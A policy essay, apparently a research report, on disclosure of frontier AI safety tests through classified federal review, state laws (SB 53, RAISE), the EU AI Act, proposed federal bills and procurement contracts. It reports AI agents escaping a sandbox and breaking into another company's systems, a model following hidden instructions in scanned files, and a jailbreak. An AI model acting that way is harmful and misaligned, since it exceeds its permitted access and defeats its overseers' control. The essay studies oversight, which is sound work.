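There are good reasons to classify the benchmark. Secrecy stops developers from training on the tasks, as it does with Gray Swan's private questions. Publishing the tasks might also show foreign hackers which weaknesses the NSA knows about and which kinds of attack it considers hard to stop. A detailed result could itself be dangerous, because it would show criminals which model was most worth stealing and for what purpose.

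Confidentiality also makes it easier for companies to take part in the programme, which is voluntary and might otherwise attract none. A developer that hands over an unreleased model risks a leak of its most valuable property, and may not want competitors to know the model exists. The order therefore provides for confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, and for protection against theft by insiders.

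Those arguments justify hiding the test questions, the detailed scores and the models, but they are much weaker for hiding the rules. Publishing which office decides, how long it may take, how a developer can contest the decision and how officials choose trusted partners would not help anyone attack a network. Semafor observes that governments don't use secret methods to approve medicines or secret tests for car safety. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable in principle but warns that an unpublished process could become permanent without input from outside government.

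Semafor also suggests a more innocent explanation, that the process is still so unformed that there is little to hide. That may well have been true in August, and it would explain why companies left the meeting without a clear definition of a covered model. It is a less convincing reason to withhold documents in November, three months after an official called the work finished.

Secrecy may also deprive buyers of foreign test results. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. AISI tested Fable's safeguards before launch, and it publishes some of its results on other models. If the framework delayed AISI's access, American agencies would lose one of the few government sources they can read without a security clearance.

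### What reaches the benefits agency

| Arrangement | Who gets the results | Subject | Does a civilian buyer get them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110, October 2023 to January 2025 | Commerce Department | Developers' own red-team results, mainly on weapons, hacking and loss of control | No duty to share them; the order is revoked |
| CAISI agreements, since August 2024 | CAISI and the developer | Dangerous capabilities and the strength of safeguards | No public duty to share them |
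| Order 14409, since June 2026 | NSA and other security offices; "AI developers and researchers as appropriate" | Advanced cyber capabilities | The order doesn't mention buyers, and the benchmark is classified |

The red-team rule in M-24-18 briefly connected testers and buyers, because agencies could use AI Safety Institute documents to help meet it. OMB dropped the rule in April 2025, and the reported framework has no such link. One person who spoke to Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) called the framework a "pre-release cooperation mechanism" and described limits on Chinese models as a separate dispute over access and procurement.

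In Order 14409, Trump told CISA to help civilian agencies get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. He also had the Treasury set up a clearinghouse where the government and companies share information about software flaws and coordinate repairs. The benefits agency might therefore receive a patch for a flaw that a frontier model had found, or use the model to search its own network, without learning how the model scored.

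A classified score would be awkward to use in a purchase. Most contracting staff have no reason to hold a high clearance, and an agency must be able to tell a losing bidder why it lost.

The finding about long scans would probably not have reached any of the three sets of officials through a formal duty. It is outside the four subjects in Biden's order, and it isn't an advanced cyber capability. CAISI's testers would have had the best chance of seeing it, because Anthropic's account suggests a cooperative developer shows them its documented vulnerabilities. The benefits agency could ask each bidder whether CAISI had tested the exact model version it was offering, and whether the developer would share what the testers found about hidden instructions. A developer could refuse, but the agency would still know the evidence existed.

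## Should frontier developers be required by law to disclose safety tests?

A general law can cover developers that sell nothing to government, directly or through an integrator, and so fall outside purchasing rules. California has had such a law since January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and the EU has its own rules for the most capable models. Members of Congress have proposed several more.

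People use "disclosure" for three duties. The first is to publish test results, which everyone can then read, including the benefits agency, rival developers and attackers. The second is to report confidentially to a few officials, who see more detail but may lack the staff or the power to use it. The third is to submit to outside tests, which give someone else access to the model or the company's records, so the developer no longer decides alone what to measure.

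### California, New York and the EU

California's law applies to any company that has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) puts heavier duties on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model gave expert-level help with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evaded control. With each new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators, which it can do in a system card.

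The state penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague. A company can face a penalty for skipping an outside test if it promised one for every model, but probably not if it promised outside tests only "where appropriate". A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

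SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries can cover models that no customer has seen. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe each redaction and keep the unredacted version for five years, but they don't have to send it to the state.

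New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended act closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Legislators replaced a computing test for large developers with a revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. They also left out the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. California's law does protect safety staff who report dangers. New York's law is stricter in other ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write further rules. In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier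 AI Models*, Pozza, Scott and White call these provisions a marked departure from California's law.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to test the models, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents. In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice that gives developers one way to show they comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, including evaluation results and their reasons for considering the risk acceptable. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators in most cases. They need to publish only summaries of the frameworks and reports, and only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the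 Act.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and the code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same computing threshold, with more duties for developers above a revenue threshold | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
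| What they disclose | Risk framework; summaries of risk assessments and results | Risk framework and transparency report | Safety framework and a detailed report on each model |
| To whom | The public; summaries on internal use go to the state | The public; incident reports go to the state | The AI Office, with some summaries for the public |
| When | At or before release; every three months for internal use | At or before release | By release, with a short extension in some cases |
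| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

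The EU could fine a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue $300 million for one violation, while California could fine it $1 million. Under SB 53, a smaller frontier developer in California must publish a basic report on each model but faces no civil penalty if it doesn't.

None of these laws would make the developer publish its finding about long scans, because a wrongly refused benefit is not legally a catastrophe. Neither state law covers the integrator or the cloud host. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that firms that only host or build on other companies' models are not frontier developers. The EU does slightly better, because the AI Act separately requires developers to disclose their models' capabilities and limits to firms that build on them.

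SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a Defense Department contract barred a developer from publishing test results for a military model, the contract would probably prevail.

### Compliance so far

SB 53's first year has produced little public evidence. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cyber capability, and the group read the framework as requiring certain safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the wording was ambiguous. The group could make the accusation only because OpenAI had published its framework, but ambiguous wording that a company wrote is a weak basis for a penalty.

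California's attorney general, the only official who can seek penalties under SB 53, does not appear to have brought a public case. The state's first incident report is not due until 2027, and its figures will be anonymous and aggregated. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. New York's law has not taken effect, and the European Commission has had the power to fine frontier developers for only four months.

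In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox, a closed environment for running software, and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. OpenAI disclosed the breach, but California's SB 53 may not have required it to tell the state. Under that law, developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in that hurt nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage might not meet any of these conditions.

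### The federal order against state AI laws

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. He told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge them in court, and the commerce secretary to list the most burdensome ones. The list was to include any that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband funding from states with such laws, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.

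The order did not cancel any state law. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that challenging one would require further agency action or a court case, and advises companies to assume that the California and New York requirements remain in full effect.

The order's exception for state procurement applies only to a bill that Trump told his advisers to draft for Congress. The bill would pre-empt, or override, state AI laws except those on certain subjects, including child safety and a state's own purchase and use of AI. It would leave California's certifications for suppliers in place but override SB 53. The exception doesn't stop the task force from suing over a state purchasing rule.

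Congress has not passed a law that overrides these state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have blocked state AI laws for three years. The draft would also have put existing federal programmes into law, according to Kelley (2026) in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a more demanding bill.

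### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines all three duties, and adds more of them as a developer grows.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started training, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each model; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish a risk framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
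| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a government-licensed verifier, who reports at least every six months |

The yearly auditor checks whether the company followed its framework. The licensed verifier also judges whether the framework is good enough, which California leaves to the company. The bill fixes two other weaknesses in SB 53. A developer that redacts a published report must send the full version to the Commerce Department, and it must report any loss of control, even if nobody is hurt. Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach within three days.

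The bill's weakest part is the verifier's standard, under which safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to measure either, and a very useful model could pass with a level of risk that would disqualify a less useful one. The verifiers would also start late. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027 and the government licensed the first verifier that December, the largest developers would have until December 2028 to hire one.

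According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would pre-empt the California and New York laws and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, but would preserve states' rules for their own purchases.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as introduced on 23 July and referred to two committees. It does not appear to have moved since, and it will die when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal AI legislation has largely stalled. But the Democrats, whose leaders have called for a bill, take control of both chambers in January, and the sponsors could then reintroduce it.

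### The AI Kill Switch Act and Amodei's outline

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on the same day, and it has the same deadline. It would require large AI companies to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. It would not require them to disclose test results. After an incident, the department could order a shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. The company would have to notify users where practicable, so the benefits agency would learn why its claims assistant had stopped working.

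The bill's reporting requirement excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The drafters probably meant to spare companies from reporting every simulated disaster, but several of the real break-ins of 2026 began during tests. A company could argue that it didn't have to report such a break-in because the model was still being tested when it reached someone else's computers.

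Anthropic's Dario Amodei published his own outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November (Amodei, 2026). It proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The essay sets out principles for legislation but doesn't include bill text.

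In June, Anthropic CEO Amodei called for mandatory testing for cyber risks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic also wanted penalties tied to a company's worldwide revenue, and state laws to remain unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous. The FRONTIER Act would require outside assessment of the largest developers but would cap most fines at $1 million per violation per day, regardless of the company's revenue.

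Other bills each focus on a single duty. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require developers to report some near misses to the government, including cases where only luck prevented serious harm. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require the most powerful models to be tested at the Department of Energy before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

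### Does voluntary disclosure suffice?

Developers published system cards before any law required them, and Anthropic gave government testers unprotected versions of its models under a voluntary agreement. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, argues that CAISI's voluntary testing already gives the government time to find threats without a new law.

A better argument for voluntary disclosure is that companies may be more candid with scientists than with regulators. In its analysis of Germany's planned AI security institute, LawAI warns that developers may share less if the institute sits inside an authority with enforcement powers, because they may fear being penalized for what they disclose. Anthropic's testers found serious flaws partly because the company gave them its list of known weaknesses. A developer whose lawyers had to approve every document might withhold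 such a list.

But voluntary disclosure fails most often at the companies least inclined to disclose, which is where buyers need it most. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google and xAI, promised to be open about how they carried out their safety commitments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish a model card for it until about three weeks later, explaining that the release had been experimental. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its card in August. Disclosure also varies widely from company to company, as scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index show.

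Under SB 53, a large developer breaks the law if it reports late on a model above the computing threshold. Google's explanation might still be a valid defense, though, because the law exempts releases whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. California should clarify that a public launch is covered, whatever the company calls it.

After the containment failures of summer 2026, LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold concluded that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reporting with a power to investigate. The companies had announced those failures themselves, which counts somewhat in favour of voluntary reporting, but outsiders can't know how many similar failures other companies kept quiet. A legal minimum for publication and incident reporting therefore seems justified. Voluntary testing could continue alongside it if the testers remain separate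 from the officials who impose penalties.

### Help for attackers and rivals

Detailed test reports can help attackers, and rivals could copy expensive test methods from them. For these reasons, lawmakers have asked for summaries and allowed redactions. It is harder to prevent developers from redacting too much. Suppose a developer calls a model's cyber risk "acceptable" in a system card but blacks out the score. In California, the developer decides what to redact, and officials don't automatically see the redacted material. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal and participating state officials could challenge a redaction in a verifier's report, and the Commerce Department would have 30 days to decide whether it was justified.

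The danger from attackers is a much weaker argument against confidential reporting, but it still applies. A government office that held details of every developer's unfixed weaknesses would be an obvious target for foreign spies. California limits access to reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know, which protects better against careless handling than against a skilled intruder. Lawmakers could reduce the damage from a theft by requiring developers to report the number of failures and the type of weakness, but not the working attack unless an investigator needs it.

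### "Regulatory capture"

Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. The charge is that Anthropic wants rules that it can afford but a new competitor can't.

The charge that disclosure laws favor large developers rests on sound economics. If audits, lawyers and reports cost $10 million a year, a company with $5 billion in revenue spends 0.2% of it on compliance, while one with $50 million spends 20%. Large developers also have the staff to sit on standards committees and suggest tests that suit their own models.

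The thresholds in these laws address much of this. Companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from most of SB 53, and only developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI would need a yearly audit under the FRONTIER Act. In a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte, his colleague Scott Franklin defended the bill as covering "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models. The thresholds may even exempt too many companies. Both have a revenue test, so a startup that had raised and spent $3 billion but had no revenue would avoid the heavier duties in each. The FRONTIER Act would also let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, even if a cheaper model became dangerous.

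The charge is stronger against mandatory testing before release, because a delay does more harm to a company with only one product. It also matters who writes the tests and who may conduct them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined OpenAI's proposal for federal rules and found that it described the pre-emption of state laws in far more detail than measurement methods, risk thresholds or the institutions that would assess developers. A company that got strict state laws replaced with a vague federal one would have captured its regulator by weakening the rules, which is the opposite of what Sacks alleges.

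Sacks is right that Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome. But other companies' leaders had backed Amodei's earlier call to slow down, though Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" for his proposals outside Anthropic. Neither Anthropic's interest nor others' reactions settle whether the plan is good. It is better to judge each duty by whether it falls on firms that could not cause the harm it addresses, and SB 53's reporting duties mostly do not.

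### Can disclosure work without a power to act?

Critics can reasonably question what SB 53's disclosure requirements achieve. A large developer could find a catastrophic risk, report it accurately and release the model anyway without violating the law, provided its own framework allowed that. The law gives California no power to stop the release. Even for the smallest company subject to it, the maximum penalty is only 0.2% of yearly revenue.

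Disclosure can still change behaviour, because people other than regulators use it. A customer can refuse to buy, an insurer can raise its price, and an employee can point out that the company's public statement is false. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. However, evidence from other fields is mixed. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post hygiene grades in 1998, and Jin and Leslie (2003) credited the grades with a large fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the data, found no such effect, and attributed the apparent fall largely to an earlier salmonella outbreak. A frontier model's risks are also much harder for customers to judge than a restaurant's hygiene grade.

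Supporters of a power to act can also cite the case of Fable 5. With no proper power in place, the Commerce Department forced the model offline with a letter that gave no details of the danger. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a final one. The secretary would have to give the basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it. The company could request a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could also go to court. The Fable 5 jailbreak was narrow and exposed abilities available in eight other models, so it would have been hard to present as an imminent threat to 50 lives. The bill would make this process the only federal way to restrict a model on those grounds, though officials could still try to cite different grounds.

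The AI Kill Switch Act has weaker protections. A company could ask the Department of Homeland Security to reconsider a shutdown order, but the order would stay in force during the review. The request would fail automatically if the department did not answer within five days. The Center for American Progress regards both bills as early attempts and wants any restriction to come with public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

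Loesel objects that such powers grow. China began requiring companies to register their algorithms in 2022, and extended registration and security assessments to public generative AI services in 2023. Regulators later withheld approval until models met the government's ideological demands. American courts and elections make the same outcome less likely, but an official whose approval is needed for every release has leverage over every developer. An emergency power is safer because a model can go on sale unless the government shows a reason to stop it. Disclosure makes that power more useful, since officials who have seen a developer's earlier results can tell a new danger from an old one.

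### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects people and companies from being forced to speak as well as from censorship. SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it defines and assesses catastrophic risk, a subject experts disagree about. A company that thinks these risks are exaggerated could argue that California is making it discuss them on the state's terms.

Two decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, support this argument. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it held that the state probably could not make online businesses write reports on how their services might harm children. The court rejected California's claim that the First Amendment did not apply because the reports were confidential, so a duty to report in confidence can raise the same constitutional problem as a duty to publish. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it ruled against a law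 that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech.

California's best reply is that governments have long required companies to disclose facts about their products. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising if the requirement was reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts disagree about how far that rule extends beyond advertising. Still, the number of times a model helped testers build a weapon is much closer to a crash-test result than to an opinion about hate speech. SB 53 also lets developers set their own risk thresholds and doesn't require them to reach particular conclusions.

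LawAI argues that AI "constitutions", the documents in which developers describe the values they want a model to have, contain protected expression, so a government that tried to rewrite one would face serious First Amendment problems. Requiring the developer to report how often the model breaks its own published rules would be easier to defend, because the government would be requesting a measurement without trying to change the values.

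No court appears to have ruled on SB 53's disclosure duties. If one struck down the framework requirement, lawmakers could still ask developers for the model version and the number of tests and failures. They could also rely more on outside testing, which mainly requires a company to give testers access. Developers might object that this access amounted to the government taking their trade secrets.

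## Is a purchase contract or a general law the better tool?

A disclosure clause in a purchase contract is easier to defend in court than a disclosure law because a developer that objects to the clause can decline to sign. That option also makes the clause easier to escape, since a developer that objects to a law must challenge it in court or leave the market.

Suppose officials want the developer's full safety-test results, including its finding about long scans. They could require the results in the contract for the claims assistant, require them in every federal AI contract, or ask Congress to require them from all frontier developers.

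| | Purchase contract | General law |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Firms that sell to government, and those of their own suppliers that accept the terms | Every developer that fits the law's definition |
| Speed | Weeks by presidential order, months with public comment | Usually a year or more |
| Legal basis | The power to set terms for purchases | The power to regulate, which needs a vote in the legislature |
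| Enforcement | Withheld payment, termination, exclusion and fraud claims | Fines, and in some bills suspension of a model |
| Durability | A president can drop the rule, though signed contracts continue | Lasts until legislators repeal it or a higher law overrides it |

### Weeks for a clause, years for a law

On 26 March 2026, President Trump signed Order 14398, which bars "racially discriminatory DEI activities" by federal contractors. The FAR Council issued a contract clause three weeks later, well before the order's 60-day deadline (Anderson, Arnholt and Barnes, 2026, *FAR Council Moves Quickly on DEI Executive Order*). Agencies had to adopt the clause by 27 April, 32 days after Trump signed the order. California's legislature took almost nine months to pass SB 53, which took effect three months later. In Europe, the AI Act's high-risk duties will take effect more than six years after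 the Act was first proposed.

The U.S. Code's *Publication of proposed regulations* (2019) requires agencies to publish a procurement policy for comment at least 60 days before it takes effect if it would have a significant effect outside the agency or a significant cost for contractors. Agencies can waive the wait only in urgent circumstances. A governmentwide clause on safety tests would almost certainly have to go through this process, but a term the benefits agency wrote for one purchase would not.

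The FAR Council did not publish its clause for comment first, and a coalition of states sued over that in June. The National Law Review's *Federal Contractor DEI Ban Under Fire Again* (2026) reports a second argument that matters for AI. The states say the FAR allows class deviations only for an agency's own specific needs, not to carry out a government-wide policy. The case was still pending in mid-October.

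GSA faces less risk from such a suit because it published the June version of its clause 124 days before the clause took effect. However, it allowed only 14 days for comment on the March draft, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). A supplier could still object that the final text differed from the draft it had commented on.

Presidents can remove purchasing rules as quickly as they make them. Biden raised the minimum wage for federal contractors by executive order in 2021. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the increase in February 2025, and Trump revoked the order the following month. Some purchasing rules do last. FedRAMP, the security approval scheme for cloud services, began as OMB guidance and soon became a requirement for selling cloud services to agencies. Congress later wrote it into law (Tillipman,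 2026, *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*).

A general law can be slow to take effect even after it passes. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that a licensing system for AI models would need new legislation from Congress, and that ordinary agency procedure might then be too slow for the technology. A disclosure duty is simpler than a licence, but officials would still have to write rules on what counts as a test result.

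### What the Procurement Act allows

A president who orders a clause into every contract usually relies on the Procurement Act of 1949. Congress passed the act to give the government an "economical and efficient system" for buying things. The act lets the president set policies he considers necessary to carry it out, but courts disagree about how much power that gives him.

The D.C. Circuit reads the Act broadly. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), it let President Carter require contractors to follow wage and price standards because the requirement had a "sufficiently close nexus" to economy and efficiency. By 2003, the court considered this test so lenient that an order could meet it even if the order might raise costs.

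Other courts read the Act more narrowly in cases about the contractor vaccine mandate. In September 2021 Biden ordered agencies to require contractors to follow Covid-19 safety guidance, including employee vaccination. In *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), Eleventh Circuit judges held that he had probably exceeded his authority. They reasoned that a president can only tell officials how to use powers that Congress has given them, and that the Act's statement of purpose grants no power. Agencies may add restrictive conditions only as far as their own needs require or another law authorises. The judges also expected Congress to give clear authorisation before a president used purchasing for something as large as a national vaccination policy.

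Most of the appeals courts that considered the mandate found that it failed even the older test, according to the law firm Wiley's *Navigating a New Judicial Landscape*. Appeals courts then split over Biden's minimum wage for federal contractors. The Ninth Circuit ruled in November 2024 that he had no authority to set it (Holland & Knight, 2024). Three months later the Fifth Circuit accepted his view that higher pay would make procurement more efficient (Schwabe, *Fifth Circuit Reverses Injunction on Federal Contractor Minimum Wage*). Whether a broad AI clause survived could therefore depend on where a supplier sued.

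A narrow disclosure clause, limited to the product being bought, should survive a legal challenge in any court. A benefits agency, for example, needs to know how often a model follows hidden instructions in scanned files, because that affects the product it is buying. The Eleventh Circuit accepted that agencies may set "specific, output-related standards" for their purchases.

The benefits agency would have a harder time justifying a demand for all the developer's test results for that model version. Whether the model can help someone make a pathogen has no bearing on disability claims. The agency has a better argument for the cyber results, because it will run the model inside its own network. A president who wanted the full set in every contract would have to argue that the government as a whole needs it. The D.C. Circuit might accept that argument, but the Eleventh Circuit probably wouldn't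 without a statute.

A clause that made developers publish their results would also need a basis in some law other than the Procurement Act. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court examined the Act and other laws behind a rule on contractors' records, and found that Congress was not concerned in those laws with "public disclosure of trade secrets or confidential business information". The Act may let an agency see the finding about long scans, but it would not let the government make the developer publish it.

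### Conditions on speech

The government can refuse to buy from a company for many reasons, but it can't make the company give up a constitutional right in exchange for a contract. Lawyers call this the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions. The Supreme Court applied it in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), when it struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The court distinguished conditions that define what the government is paying for from conditions that use the money to control speech outside the programme.

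A demand for test results on the model inside the claims assistant is clearly of the first kind, because the buyer is asking the seller about the product. A contract that required the developer to endorse the administration's view of AI risk, or to stop criticising it in public, would be of the second kind. A demand for results on all the developer's other models falls between the two, and is harder to defend the less those models have to do with the purchase.

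Recent cases on diversity programmes suggest how courts might treat an AI clause. Wiessner (2026) reports in *US judge won't block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors* that Judge Adam Abelson declined to block Order 14398 in October 2026 because it bars only conduct that is already illegal. That reasoning wouldn't help a disclosure clause, because it is normally legal for a developer to keep its test results from customers. But the challengers' lawyers understood the ruling to limit the order to work on the contract that contains the clause, and an AI clause with the same limit would be safer from legal challenge.

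In February the Fourth Circuit rejected a similar challenge to earlier orders but left contractors free to sue if an agency terminated a particular contract in violation of their speech rights (JD Supra's *Fourth Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against DEI Executive Orders*). A developer might therefore have to sign or refuse the contract before it could challenge the clause.

### Remedies for a broken promise

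If the contract requires the integrator to deliver the developer's test report, the benefits agency can withhold payment until the report arrives. If the integrator never delivers it, the agency can terminate the contract for cause. The agency can also terminate the contract for its own convenience at any time if it pays for the work done. For serious misconduct, officials can debar a company from new federal contracts, usually for up to three years.

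Officials can use some of these powers against a firm that refuses to add a new clause to an existing contract. For Order 14398, the FAR Council told contracting officers to consider terminating the contract for convenience if the firm refuses, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAR Council Issues Deviation Implementing EO 14398* (2026).

The False Claims Act provides a stronger penalty for lying. Suppose the contract asks whether the model has any known weakness with particular kinds of document. The integrator certifies that the model has none and reports an overall failure rate of 2%, although the developer's internal report shows a rate of 8% for long scans. The government would have to prove each point in the table.

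| What the government must prove | Useful evidence | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| The statement was false or a misleading half-truth | The internal report on long scans | The question was too vague to cover scans |
| The integrator knew, deliberately avoided knowing, or recklessly ignored the risk | An email in which a manager tells staff not to ask the developer | It honestly relied on the published system card |
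| The statement was material, meaning that it could influence payment | The agency had rejected another bidder for the same weakness | The agency learned of the problem in May and kept paying until December |
| The integrator claimed payment on the strength of it | Twelve monthly invoices | The agency would have paid anyway |

Materiality is often the hardest point to prove under the False Claims Act. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that the government can't make a requirement material just by calling it material, and that if the government pays in full despite knowing of a violation, that is strong evidence the requirement was not material. OMB's advice to label its bias requirements as material therefore achieves little by itself. An agency that wants to rely on the Act has to act as if the test results matter, including by stopping payment when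 they turn out to be false.

If the agency paid $2 million for an assistant worth $1.4 million, it lost $600,000. Under the Act, the vendor would owe triple that loss, or $1.8 million, plus a penalty for each false claim. Twelve invoices at the 2025 minimum of about $14,000 each would add $168,000. An employee who exposed the lie by filing the case could receive between 15% and 30% of the total, or roughly $295,000 to $590,000, while SB 53 offers no such reward.

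The developer could also be liable under the Act, but only if it knowingly caused the false claim, for example by giving the integrator invented figures for the bid. A developer that published a true overall rate and said nothing about long scans would probably not be liable, so an agency that wants protection has to ask a precise question and get a certified answer.

In *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (2026), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman criticised GSA's March draft for putting this risk on the wrong company. She imagines a small firm that sells a document tool built on Claude. The draft would have made the firm answer for Anthropic's compliance, which it had no practical way to check, and a whistleblower would have found it much easier to sue the firm than Anthropic. GSA has since narrowed those duties, but any clause that made an integrator certify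 a developer's full results would recreate the problem.

### A day's revenue

An agency's threat to take its business elsewhere works only if the seller values that business. In mid-2025 the Defense Department signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's ran for two years, so the company could expect at most $100 million a year on average.

In a November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, a rate of $68 billion a year. The agreement would be about 0.15% of that. The full $200 million is slightly more than the company takes in each day. *The Wall Street Journal* put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion in late November. If OpenAI earned its entire $200 million in one year, that would be 0.4% of its revenue.

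The department's threat had more force when it signed the agreements. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and three months' worth of the agreement, $25 million, would have been 1.8% of that. Twelve months later, the same amount was about 0.15% of quarterly revenue. Individual civilian buyers have even less influence. The Federation of American Scientists calculates from 2023 data that the median state AI contract is worth about $1 million, which Anthropic now takes in every eight minutes.

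A ceiling is an imperfect measure of federal sales because an agency may spend much less, and the figure leaves out sales through cloud hosts and integrators. But even if Anthropic's federal sales were ten times the yearly ceiling, they would be about 1.5% of its revenue. A company would probably not disclose damaging test results to protect so small a share of its revenue if it expected the disclosure to cost it more elsewhere.

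The dispute over Claude is consistent with this. Anthropic gave up the agreement rather than drop its two limits, and its revenue more than doubled in the following quarter. By then a court had blocked part of the government's exclusion, so the company never felt the full effect.

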